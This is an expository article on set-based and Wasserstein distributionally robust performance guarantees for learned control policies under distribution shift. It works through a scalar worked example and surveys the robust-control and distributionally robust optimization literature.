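# Set-based disturbance guarantees and Wasserstein distributional guarantees for learned policies outside their training distribution

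## Two kinds of guarantee for a policy in an unfamiliar environment

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that picks an action from the current state of a system or from sensor readings of that state. It can be a simple formula or a neural network with millions of weights. Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and they are then used in environments that differ from the simulator in ways that are not fully known. Two families of methods bound how badly a policy can perform there. A set-based guarantee is a bound that holds for every disturbance in a stated set, however improbable. A Wasserstein guarantee is a bound on the average cost that holds for every probability distribution within a stated Wasserstein distance of the training distribution.

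A policy acting in an environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines this by five components: states, actions, a reward for every transition, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Fixing the policy closes the loop, because the state then determines the action (or its probabilities) and the system runs without further choices. One such run is an episode, and its cost, J, is the total or average of the costs at each step. Grand-Clément maximises reward instead, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.

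A point on a line is enough to make this concrete. Let x(t) be its distance from where it should be, u(t) the push that the policy applies, and w(t) everything else that moves it:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The policy applies a control proportional to the error, u = −k x, and the cost of each step is x² + u², which penalizes both error and control effort. With k = ½, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = ½ x(t) + w(t), where the disturbance w is an outside force, noise, or the effect of a wrong model. The cost of each step is then 1.25 x².

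### What can change between training and use

The nominal distribution is the distribution of disturbances or environments in training, and it is usually known only through samples. The deployment distribution is the one the policy meets in use. "Out of distribution" means that the two differ, without specifying what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the starting state, the observation, the dynamics, the reward, and the implementation of the policy (such as its numerical precision). Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already sorted the field in a similar way, by which part of the decision process varies. Wibowo and colleagues mapped a selection of robustness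 studies and found none that tested a changed observation mechanism or a changed implementation. In the benchmarks they compared, no method performed best under every kind of change.

Changed forces enter the point-on-a-line model as a different w, and changed physics can enter the same way. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat higher friction at test time as an extra force at the contact points, directed against the motion. Suppose the true system on the line is x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t) + g(t), with gusts g no larger than 0.8. The model omits the 0.1 x term, so the disturbance becomes w = 0.1 x + g. With k = ½ and a start at zero, x never exceeds 2 in size and w never exceeds 1, so any guarantee for disturbances up to 1 also covers the modelling error. With a weaker policy, k = 0.2, x can climb towards 8 and w towards 1.6. The size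 of the disturbance can therefore depend on the policy, which is easy to forget when choosing a set in advance.

Changes in the observations are harder to handle. A sensor error e has the same effect on the point as an extra push of −½ e, so small errors fit inside w. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control under Partial Observability* (Hajar, Kargin and Hassibi, 2023) instead keeps measurement noise as a term separate from w. A sensor that reports left as right turns the closed loop into x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) + w(t), which diverges, and no bounded set of disturbances covers that change. Observation statistics may not reveal such a change. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time. After the shift, it starts there 30% of the time and its camera mirrors the scene. Before the agent moves, the distribution of observations is the same in both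 cases, so any distance between the two distributions is zero.

If the task changes, for example because the target moves, J is no longer the relevant cost, so a bound on J does not guarantee performance on the new task.

### The two statements

Anyone who offers a guarantee for a policy in an unfamiliar environment has to specify the quantity it bounds, the environments it covers, the confidence with which it holds, and what it assumes about the model. Set-based guarantees are older and simpler than Wasserstein guarantees. *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) defines the guaranteed performance of a decision as any number that exceeds its cost for all disturbances in the admissible set W. The Wasserstein version replaces the single disturbance with a distribution Q, and the cost with its expectation under Q.

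| | Set-based guarantee | Wasserstein guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | For all w in W, J(policy, w) ≤ b | For all Q within distance r of the nominal distribution, the expectation of J(policy, w) under Q is ≤ b |
| Quantity bounded | The cost of every single episode | The average cost over many episodes |
| Environments covered | Every disturbance in W, whatever its probability | Every distribution in the ball of radius r |
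| Confidence | No exceptions, provided w stays in W | No exceptions for the average, provided Q lies in the ball |
| Assumptions about the model | Whatever the model gets wrong fits inside w | The same, plus a nominal distribution and a sensible distance between disturbances |

The two bounds hold only if W and r, respectively, are large enough. A value chosen from data may be too small, so the guarantee then holds only with some probability. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) gives a radius, computed from the number of samples N, at which the ball contains the true distribution with high probability. Grand-Clément gives a similar result for sets of transition probabilities. If a set built from random data has a 95% chance of containing the true ones, then the policy with the best worst-case return over that set has at least a 95% chance of achieving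 that return or better.

### Distance between distributions

The Wasserstein distance comes from a problem about moving earth. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan lists how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other. Each plan has an average value of d to the power p, where d is the distance a unit of sand moves. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the p-th root of the smallest such average.

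Suppose a gust is −1 or +1 in training and −1 or +2 in deployment, with each value having probability ½. The optimal transport plan leaves the probability at −1 in place and moves the other half from +1 to +2. The Wasserstein distance is ½ × 1 = 0.5 for order 1 and the square root of ½ × 1², about 0.71, for order 2. Now suppose instead that the gust in deployment is −1 with probability 0.5, +1 with probability 0.49 and +51 with probability 0.01. The order 1 distance is still 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, but the order 2 distance is the square root of 0.01 × 50², which is 5. A higher order therefore gives more weight to rare, very large gusts.

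The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more familiar way to compare distributions, averages the logarithm of the ratio between their densities. It is infinite if a distribution puts mass where the nominal one has none, so a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training coin contains only coins with the same two gusts and different odds. A Wasserstein ball can also include new gusts, such as +2, which add more to the distance the farther they are from the old ones.

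### Two worst cases on the line

Both guarantees concern a worst case, and we can compute each for the same policy, k = ½, starting at x = 0. In training, a coin flip sets w to −1 or +1 independently at every step. The variance v of x settles where v = v/4 + 1, so v = 4/3, and the average cost per step is 1.25 × 4/3, about 1.67.

For the set-based guarantee, let W contain every sequence with |w(t)| ≤ 1. The state never leaves the interval from −2 to 2, because ½ × 2 + 1 = 2, so the cost per step is at most 5. A constant disturbance of +1 brings the cost arbitrarily close to 5.

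Suppose the Wasserstein guarantee has order 2 and radius ½, and deployment also draws its gusts independently from a single distribution Q with mean m and standard deviation s. Gelbrich's inequality, which Kuhn and colleagues prove, then implies m² + (s − 1)² ≤ ¼ for every Q in the ball. The long-run average cost is 5m² + (5/3)s², and its maximum under that constraint is 3.75, at m = 0 and s = 1.5. The worst-case distribution is the coin with its gusts stretched to −1.5 and +1.5.

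The bounds 3.75 and 5 hold for different disturbances, so one is not a tighter version of the other. Gusts of ±1.5 lie outside W, and a run of them in the same direction can push the cost of a single step towards 11.25 even though the average stays at 3.75. The steady push of +1 lies outside the ball, at distance √2 from the coin, and its cost approaches 5.

*Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (2021) explains the difference using an imagined opponent who sees the state and responds to it. The opponent picks a disturbance vector in the set-based game of classical control, whereas in the Wasserstein game it picks a distribution from which the disturbance is drawn at random. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) helps illustrate what a radius means by solving a problem similar to the point on a line, but in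 continuous time and with a push that cannot exceed 1. In that problem, an opponent with radius θ has exactly the same effect as cutting the controller's strength from 1 to 1 − θ, so the controller has no effective strength left at θ = 1.

### Two lines of descent

Set-based guarantees come from control engineering. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace them to Bulgakov, who asked in the 1940s how far a system could end up from its target if the input at each stage stays within a bound. Versions with an opponent followed in the early 1960s. Gadzhiev capped the total energy of the disturbance over the whole run, while Stikhin capped each step separately, and researchers still work with both kinds of set. Progress then stalled, partly because even for linear systems these min-max problems lack the strong duality that would have made them manageable.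 Interest returned in the 1980s, when Zames recast the total-energy problem as minimising the H-infinity norm, which for a linear system is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy (energy being the sum of squares over the run). Glover and Doyle turned that into recursions an engineer can compute. (Mannini and Rawlings complain that this success also steered the field towards systems that start at rest, and away from the harder case of a system already far from its target.)

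Pinto and colleagues applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning, citing H-infinity control as their inspiration. They train a second network, the adversary, to apply forces that make the policy fail, and they alternate between training the two. The strength of the adversary's forces plays the role of the set's size. This method produces a policy with good test scores but no certificate, meaning a proved upper bound.

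Kuhn and colleagues trace the distributional approach to operations research, crediting Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The motive has stayed much the same: a decision optimised for one assumed distribution can do badly if the assumption is wrong. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, drops probabilities and guards against every point in a set, but it treats unlikely points the same as likely ones and can become too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against a set of distributions instead. Early sets fixed a few moments, such as mean and variance, and so included very different distributions that share those moments. Later sets were balls around the observed data. Pflug and Wozabal studied transport-based balls in 2007, and around 2018 several groups used duality to turn the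 worst case over a Wasserstein ball into a finite convex problem.

Robust Markov decision processes apply this kind of thinking to sequential decisions. Grand-Clément dates them to 1973 and their active period to the mid-2000s onwards. The analyst collects all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. Because the set contains probability distributions, the opponent chooses distributions here too. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Yang from 2017 for drawing a Wasserstein ball around the nominal dynamics. *Minimax control of ambiguous linear stochastic systems using the Wasserstein metric* (2020) connects the two lines of work by presenting its method as a "distributional generalization" of H-infinity control. Its reason is that, when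 the sampled disturbances average to zero, the H-infinity opponent's disturbance is the mean of the Wasserstein opponent's distribution.

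## Guarantees against every disturbance in a set

Most set-based guarantees use one of three sets of admissible disturbances. If the disturbance has a limited size at each step, one can prove that the state never leaves a region. If it has finite total energy over the whole run, one can prove that the total cost never exceeds a fixed multiple of that energy. If it is the output of an unknown system that takes the state as its input, which is how control engineers usually describe model error, one can prove that the closed loop stays stable. For the point on a line, all three proofs are short.

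### Disturbances of limited size

Suppose |w(t)| ≤ c at every step and the policy is u = −k x, with 0 < k ≤ 1. The closed loop is x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) + w(t), so

|x(t+1)| ≤ (1 − k) |x(t)| + c

If |x(t)| ≤ c/k, the right-hand side is at most (1 − k)c/k + c, which equals c/k. A state between −c/k and c/k therefore stays in that interval at the next step for any allowed w, and by induction at every later step. No smaller interval around zero has this property, because a constant disturbance of c drives the state arbitrarily close to c/k. With k = ½ and c = 1, this is the interval from −2 to 2 that gave the bound of 5 on the cost of a step. A state that starts outside the interval moves toward it, since the excess of |x| over c/k is multiplied by at most 1 − k at each step. From x = 10, the same policy brings the state within 2.25 of the target in five steps.

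Control engineers call such an interval robustly invariant. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) defines a set as robustly invariant if every state in it satisfies the state constraints and every possible next state is also in the set. The possible next states include those produced by any allowed disturbance and any allowed matrix multiplying the state, and both may change arbitrarily from step to step. In the earlier example with a true coefficient of 1.1 and gusts up to 0.8, the limit of 2 on the state holds even if the closed-loop factor varies between 0.5 and 0.6, since 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2. In higher dimensions, if the undisturbed state decays at least as fast as C ρ^t, the same argument gives a bound of C c/(1 − ρ), which reduces to c/k when C = 1 and ρ = 1 − k.

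Usually the constraints are given, and the engineer wants to know which starting states are safe. To find the largest robustly invariant set inside the constraints, Wang and Axehill start with every allowed state, remove those from which some admissible disturbance leads outside the remaining set, and repeat until nothing changes. With k = ½, c = 1 and constraints at ±3, nothing is removed, because the next state after 3 is at most 2.5. With constraints at ±1.5, the first pass leaves the interval from −1 to 1, the second leaves only the point 0, and the third leaves nothing, so no starting state is safe. If the constraint set is closed, the disturbances are bounded and the undisturbed system decays exponentially, Wang and Axehill prove that no starting state is safe exactly when the smallest closed robustly invariant set (here the interval from −2 to 2) does not fit inside the constraints.

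A stronger policy may fix this. With k = 1, the interval shrinks to ±1, which fits between the walls. But beyond some disturbance size, no policy works. If the policy's push cannot exceed U and c > U, a steady disturbance of c moves the state away by at least c − U per step, whatever the policy does. The policy must also choose u before w arrives, so the next state can land anywhere in an interval of width 2c, and no policy can hold the state within a target narrower than ±c. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives conditions of this kind for general linear systems, as formulas that need almost no numerical optimisation. The critical disturbance size depends mainly on how fast the system diverges if it is unstable, while the shapes of the sets matter more for stable systems.

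The argument extends to nonlinear policies and systems if |x| is replaced with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step when there is no disturbance. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) build such a function into a reinforcement-learning reward. They prove that the optimal policy for that reward brings the state to the target exponentially fast and, in discrete time, that the closed loop tolerates bounded disturbances. They then train a humanoid robot to walk with this reward. Training only approximates the optimal policy, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the network on the robot.

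### Disturbances of finite energy

If no one knows how large a gust can be, it is hard to set a limit on each one. A guarantee can instead cover every disturbance with finite energy (the sum of w²) and bound the cost relative to that energy. The l2 gain, which extends the H-infinity norm to nonlinear systems, is the square root of the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy, starting from rest. If the output consists of x and u, its energy is the total cost. Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, write the same quantity as the square root of the worst total cost over all disturbances of energy at most 1. The two definitions are equivalent for linear systems because doubling w quadruples both energies.

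One could search over disturbances for the worst ratio, but there is a neater proof. It uses a storage function V, which is zero at the target and never negative, and which one can think of as energy held in the system. If

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ γ² w(t)² − (cost of step t)

for every state and every w, the l2 gain is at most γ. This is a dissipation inequality, and its right-hand side is the supply rate. Energy enters through the disturbance and leaves as cost, and the store cannot grow by more than the difference.

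Take k = 1. Then x(t+1) = w(t) and u = −x, and a step costs 2x². With V(x) = 2x²,

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = 2w(t)² − 2x(t)²

so V rises by 2w² minus the step cost. Adding this up over T steps makes the left-hand side collapse to V(x(T)) − V(x(0)), and since V(x(T)) cannot be negative, the total cost is at most 2 Σ w² + V(x(0)). From rest, the cost is at most twice the disturbance energy, and the gain is at most √2. It is exactly √2, because a single gust of size 1 costs 2 at the next step and nothing afterwards.

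For k = ½ the function V(x) = 2.5x² works, and a little algebra gives

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) = 5w² − 1.25x² − 2.5(w − x/2)²

The final term is never positive and the step cost is 1.25x², so the gain is at most √5, about 2.24. The final term is zero when w = x/2, a push that keeps the state constant, so a long enough steady push brings the gain arbitrarily close to √5. The square of this bound, 5, is also the worst step cost for gusts up to 1, because a steady push is the worst case for both. In systems with several state variables, the two numbers generally differ.

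These proofs hold for w of any size. The k = 1 policy keeps its gain of √2 when a gust of 100 arrives, but the bound on its cost is then 20,000, and the actual cost reaches that bound. For disturbances that never stop, and so have infinite energy, the bound limits the average cost per step over a long run to γ² times the mean square gust. For the training coin, with gusts of ±1, that limit is 5 for k = ½, while the actual average is 1.67.

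Large disturbances are more of a problem in a nonlinear system, because they can push the state out of the region where the dissipation inequality has been checked. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, therefore require both a robustly invariant region for disturbances up to a stated size and a dissipation inequality that holds inside it. Their test case is a pendulum that a motor balances upright, with a torque limit of 0.75 N·m (barely more than gravity's largest torque) and disturbances of up to 0.075 N·m. They certify an l2 gain of 100 from disturbance torque to the pendulum's angle and speed. This bound is weak, because a persistent disturbance of 0.075 N·m could produce a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5, in radians and radians per second combined, without violating it. The invariant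 region probably provides most of the useful information.

A storage function can also describe the system before a policy is attached, with the control input in place of the disturbance. In *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to represent the storage function and the supply rate, then derive the policy from the supply rate. The stability proof uses only the dissipation inequality, so the policy stabilises any other system that satisfies the same inequality. To apply the guarantee in an unfamiliar environment, someone still has to check that the inequality holds there.

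### Errors in the model

Let the true system be x(t+1) = (1 + d) x(t) + u(t) + g(t), where the model assumes d = 0 and g is an outside force. The disturbance is then w = d x + g. Its size depends on the policy through x, so it is hard to bound in advance. The usual approach is to describe the model error as an operator Δ, which maps the whole history of one signal to another signal, and to assume only that its l2 gain is below some number. *Robust Event-Based Control* (2022) lists two common forms of this error. In the additive form, the true system is the model plus Δ. In the multiplicative form, it is (1 + Δ) times the model, so the error grows with the model's response.

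The main tool is the small-gain theorem, which goes back to Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. Suppose the known part of the loop turns w into x with gain γ₁, and the unknown part turns x back into a disturbance with gain γ₂. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop is stable, meaning that outside forces of finite energy produce states of finite energy. Write ‖x‖ for the square root of the energy of x. Then

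‖x‖ ≤ γ₁ ‖w‖ ≤ γ₁ (γ₂ ‖x‖ + ‖g‖), and so ‖x‖ ≤ γ₁ ‖g‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

A signal that goes once around the loop comes back smaller, and the echoes add up to something finite. (The rearrangement assumes that ‖x‖ is finite, so the careful version applies it to the first T steps and lets T grow.)

On the line, if x starts at zero, then ‖x‖ ≤ (1 − k)‖x‖ + ‖w‖, so γ₁ = 1/k. Multiplication by d has gain |d|, so the theorem guarantees stability when |d| < k. For k = ½, that is any d between −0.5 and 0.5.

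For a constant d, we can compute the exact range that keeps the system stable. The closed loop is x(t+1) = (1 + d − k) x(t) + g(t), which is stable when the factor 1 + d − k lies strictly between −1 and 1, or k − 2 < d < k. With k = ½, that is −1.5 < d < 0.5. The small-gain condition gives the same upper limit, but its lower limit is only −0.5. In general, the small-gain range is a fraction k of the exact one, so for a weak policy with k = 0.1 it excludes nine tenths of the stable values of d.

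This is partly justified, because the theorem covers much more than constant gains. If the error acts with a delay, so that w(t) = d x(t−1), the lower limit of the stable range rises from −1.5 to −1. The limit is about −0.6 with a delay of five steps, and it approaches −0.5, the small-gain value, as the delay grows. *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (Shukla and Bamieh, 2024) describes the general pattern. If the known part responds most strongly to a constant signal, as the point on a line does, a constant gain is enough to destabilise the loop. Otherwise the standard way to build a destabilising error uses a delay.

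Shukla and Bamieh also note that, for a linear time-invariant system, the small-gain theorem is an if-and-only-if statement about all linear errors below a given gain, so it is conservative only when some of those errors cannot occur. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) extends the "only if" half to certain time-varying systems connected to an unknown nonlinear part. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a version for nonlinear systems, using a modified notion of gain. A less conservative guarantee therefore requires knowing more about the model error than its gain.

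### Why no probability is needed, but a model is

Each of these proofs starts from an inequality that holds for every admissible disturbance, so the guarantee applies to any distribution over those disturbances, even if gusts depend on one another or on the state. Suppose the first gust on the line is a fair coin flip between −1 and +1, and each later gust has the same sign as the state. Each gust is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, as in training, but every run is now a steady push in one direction. With k = ½, the step cost approaches 5 instead of averaging 1.67, but stays within the bound of 5.

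Model errors have this character, since w = 0.1x depends on the state and changes as slowly as the state does. Deliberate attacks also have it. Trodden and colleagues consider an attacker who injects false data of limited size into the control signal and watches the state to choose when to start. When the size limit exceeds a critical value, the operator cannot keep the state in the safe region, even after detecting the attack.

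What the proofs cannot do without is a model of the dynamics. Since w is whatever the model fails to predict, without a model there is no w to bound. The factor 1 − k, which appears in all the proofs, also comes from the model. Wang and Tang point out that the classical ways to compute a policy with the smallest possible l2 gain, through Riccati equations or convex programs, need the model explicitly. They propose a search that needs only the worst-case cost of each candidate policy, and they prove that it gets within ε of the optimum with high probability, after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε³. Someone still has to supply those worst-case costs. (Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, treat this problem as a benchmark for direct policy search, because its objective is neither convex nor smooth.)

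Recorded data can partly replace the model. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) builds a safe policy for a system with three state variables from 20 recorded transitions, each with an added disturbance drawn from W. So W is still an assumption even when the dynamics come from data.

### Is a worst case over a set too cautious?

The standard objection to these methods is that they give up too much average performance for safety. Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust H2/H-infinity control under stochastic requirements*, argue that worst-case design is often conservative because very rare combinations of parameters drive it. The example on the line shows a mild form of this problem. Among linear policies, k = 1 has the smallest worst-case step cost for gusts up to 1, at 2 compared with 5 for k = ½. But on the training coin, k = 1 has an average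 cost of 2, which is 20% higher than the 1.67 for k = ½.

An oversized set makes this worse. The bound on the line grows with c², so assuming gusts up to 2 when they never exceed 1 quadruples it. *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulation. When the assumed bound was far too large, the invariant set grew until it could contain the starting state, and the controller then relied on a fixed linear feedback from the beginning. But in the same experiments, with disturbances of up to 0.1 in each of four components, the two controllers without a robust design diverged, while the two robust ones stabilised the system.

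The usual reply is that W is a choice, and that a better-shaped set removes much of the waste. The small-gain example illustrates this. The theorem gave |d| < 0.5 when the exact range was −1.5 to 0.5, because we centred the error on d = 0 and the exact range is centred on d = −0.5. If we move the nominal model to d = −0.5, the closed loop without error becomes x(t+1) = w(t), which has gain 1. The theorem then allows any deviation smaller than 1 from the new centre, which is the whole exact range.

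The shape of the set also matters when disturbances have several dimensions. If each of four components lies between −1 and 1, the smallest ball around that box has almost five times its volume, so a policy that must withstand the whole ball must also withstand disturbances that cannot happen. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets* (2026) uses ellipsoids and acknowledges this conservatism when the true limits apply to each component separately. In its comparison with two rival methods, no method was best overall. A method based on zonotopes (polytopes formed by adding line segments) gave the tightest bound on the first state variable in all three test cases, while another method did better on the second variable in two of them.

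Engineers can weight a set of finite-energy disturbances by frequency. *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics* (2025) uses one weight to require strong rejection of wind and gusts, which act mostly at low frequencies, and another to attenuate sensor noise at high frequencies. Without such weights, an H-infinity design treats disturbances at all frequencies as equally plausible.

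A set can also depend on the state. In the example with a coefficient of 1.1 and gusts up to 0.8, the disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 0.8 + 0.1|x|. A single fixed bound that covers every policy down to k = 0.2 has to be c = 1.6, which gives an interval of ±3.2 for k = ½. With the state-dependent set, the interval is ±0.8/(k − 0.1), which is ±2 for k = ½. If there are no gusts, only model error, the state-dependent set also guarantees that the state converges to zero, since |x(t+1)| ≤ 0.6|x(t)|. A fixed set cannot guarantee this because it always allows a constant push.

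A controller can also start with a generous disturbance set and shrink it during use. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC* (2025) does this for a controller that replans the next few steps at every step. The controller measures the disturbance and updates a smaller learned set as measurements come in. The guarantee then depends on how well the learned set covers future disturbances, which is a statistical question.

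Some of the conservatism comes from the certification method rather than from W. Junnarkar and colleagues first certified their pendulum with a method that replaces the sine function and the torque limit with quadratic bounds, which gave a region of area 0.16 (in radians times radians per second). They then kept the same controller, storage function and disturbance limit, but used a neural-network verification tool that works with the functions directly. The certified region was 51 times larger, at 8.2, and the computation took nine minutes instead of about two seconds. When they assumed a motor error of up to 25% of the commanded torque, the same change of method enlarged the region 7.6 times. A small certified region is therefore weak evidence that the policy is fragile or that W is too large.

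Part of the objection remains. Trimming a set removes disturbances that cannot happen, but a disturbance that can happen once in a million runs still counts as much as one that happens every day. Kassarian and colleagues propose minimising the conditional value-at-risk instead, the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases. On a mechanical system this improved overall performance considerably, but performance degraded somewhat in very rare configurations. Their method has to assign probabilities to the configurations to identify the rare ones, which a set-based guarantee does not need.

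## Guarantees over a Wasserstein ball of distributions

Computing a Wasserstein guarantee involves a search over the infinitely many distributions in the ball, which a duality theorem reduces to a search over a single number.

One gust is enough to follow the argument. Suppose the point on the line starts at its target, a gust w hits it once, and the policy with k = ½ brings it back. The states are w, w/2, w/4 and so on, and each step costs 1.25 times the square of the state, so the episode costs

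J(w) = (5/3) w²

The training data are two gusts, −1 and +1, so the nominal average cost is 5/3, about 1.67. We want the highest average cost under any distribution of gusts within order-2 Wasserstein distance ½ of the empirical distribution of those two samples.

### From a ball of distributions to one number

Write ŵ₁, …, ŵ_N for the samples, d for the distance between two disturbances, r for the radius and p for the order. "Sup" stands for the supremum, the lowest number that nothing in the collection exceeds. The theorem states that

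sup of E_Q[J(w)] over all Q in the ball = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ r^p + (1/N) Σᵢ sup over w of [ J(w) − λ d(w, ŵᵢ)^p ] }

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved it for order 1 and costs that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, proved it for every order, for any nominal distribution and for a much wider range of costs. The basic idea is to replace a limit on distance with a price:

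1. Every distribution in the ball comes from the samples through a transport plan. Each sample carries probability 1/N, and the plan spreads that probability over new places. The plan stays within budget if the average of d^p, over all the probability it moves, is at most r^p.
2. Now drop the budget and charge λ for each unit of d^p, with a fixed refund of λ r^p. A plan within budget pays no more than the refund, so its total is at least its average cost. The highest total over all plans, within budget or not, is therefore an upper bound on the worst case.
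3. Without a shared budget, we can find the worst plan for each sample separately. Spreading a sample over several places can't beat sending all of it to the best place, because an average never exceeds a maximum. So the search over distributions becomes a search for one point per sample.
4. Each λ gives an upper bound, and the bound is a convex function of λ, so finding the lowest one is easy.

These steps show only that the left side is at most the right side, which is enough for a certificate because any λ gives a valid bound. To prove equality, Gao and Kleywegt consider the best λ, where neither raising nor lowering λ improves the bound. They show that the best moves at this λ, possibly after mixing two sets of them, use up the budget. The moves then form a distribution inside the ball whose average cost matches the bound, or a sequence of distributions whose average costs get arbitrarily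 close to it.

For the single gust, (5/3)w² − λ(w − ŵ)² has a finite maximum when λ > 5/3. The maximum is at w = λŵ/(λ − 5/3), and its value is (5/3)λ/(λ − 5/3) for both samples. The bound to minimise is therefore

λ/4 + (5/3) λ/(λ − 5/3)

The minimum is at λ = 5, where the bound is 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75. With this λ, the samples move from ±1 to ±1.5, an average squared distance of exactly ¼. This is the earlier stretched coin, which gave a long-run average of 3.75 per step. The two values agree because the costs of independent, mean-zero gusts add. The multiplier λ is also the bound's sensitivity to r², so a small increase in r² raises the bound by about five times as much.

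The theorem is useful only if we can compute the inner supremum. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) states the result for a general transport cost, with the same condition. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that when the cost J is a maximum of concave functions of w, the problem becomes a finite convex program. It becomes a linear program if those functions are affine and d is the 1-norm or ∞-norm distance. If the concavity assumption fails, their program still gives an upper bound, though perhaps a loose one. For a neural-network policy, J can have many local maxima in w, which makes the global maximum hard to find.

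### What the worst-case distribution looks like

Gao and Kleywegt also show that, for N samples, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points. In this distribution, each sample's probability mass moves to a single point, except that at most one sample's mass splits between two points.

When the guarantee concerns a failure probability, the worst-case distribution may split a sample's probability between two points. Suppose there is a wall 2 units from the target on each side, so a gust of size 2 or more drives the point into it. An engineer has recorded ten gusts. The largest have sizes 1.8, 1.7 and 1.4, so none of the ten causes a failure. A ball of order 1 and radius 0.08 allows a total movement of 0.8 across the ten samples. The worst case first moves the samples closest to 2. Moving 1.8 to 2 uses 0.2 and moving 1.7 to 2 uses 0.3. The remaining 0.3 is enough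 to move only half of the probability of the sample at 1.4, so the other half stays there. The worst-case failure probability is therefore 2.5 out of 10, or 25%, although the recorded failure rate is zero.

Sometimes no distribution attains the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with one sample at 0 and a cost of max(0, w − 1), which could be the overshoot past a line at 1. With order 1, moving probability m from 0 to r/m uses the whole budget r and gives an average cost of r − m. The average approaches its supremum r as m shrinks, but never reaches it. The bound is still correct, but there is no worst-case distribution for stress-testing the policy, which is one of the uses they propose for such distributions. Under their assumptions, a worst-case distribution does exist if the possible disturbances form a closed and bounded set, or if the cost is a single concave function.

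A Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite set of samples can only reweight them, so it never contains a continuous true distribution, whatever its radius, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out. Grouping the samples into bins avoids this but creates another problem, which Gao and Kleywegt illustrate with the grey levels of a photograph that lost some contrast because the camera was poor. In Kullback–Leibler divergence, the true image is 5.05 from the recorded one, and a version far too dark to make out is only 2.33 away, so any ball that includes the true image also includes the dark one. In Wasserstein distance of order 1, the true image is at 30.7 and the dark one at 84.0, so a ball can include the true image without the dark one.

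The structure of the worst case also means that a set-based guarantee can approximate a Wasserstein guarantee to any accuracy. Suppose each of the N samples is copied K times, and the copies can move in any way that keeps their average d^p at most r^p. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the highest average cost over these movements rises to the Wasserstein bound as K grows, and that under mild conditions the gap shrinks like 1/(NK). For a concave cost, K = 1 is enough. Each element of the admissible set is then a whole collection of gusts instead of a single gust, with a shared limit on how far the gusts move.

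### The Lipschitz bound

For order 1 there is a shortcut that avoids the search altogether. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of J, the most that the cost can change per unit change in the disturbance. If we set λ = L, then J(w) − L d(w, ŵ) is never more than J(ŵ), so no sample gains by moving, and the theorem gives

worst-case average ≤ nominal average + r × L

Suppose the cost of an episode is the total distance from the target instead of its square. The cost of a single gust is then |w| + |w|/2 + |w|/4 + …, which is 2|w|. The Lipschitz constant is 2, the nominal average is 2, and for r = ½ the bound is 3. Many distributions attain this bound, including those made by stretching the coin to ±1.5, moving the gust of +1 to +2, or moving 1% of the probability from +1 to +51. When the cost grows linearly, a common small shift and a rare enormous one can be equally bad within an order-1 ball.

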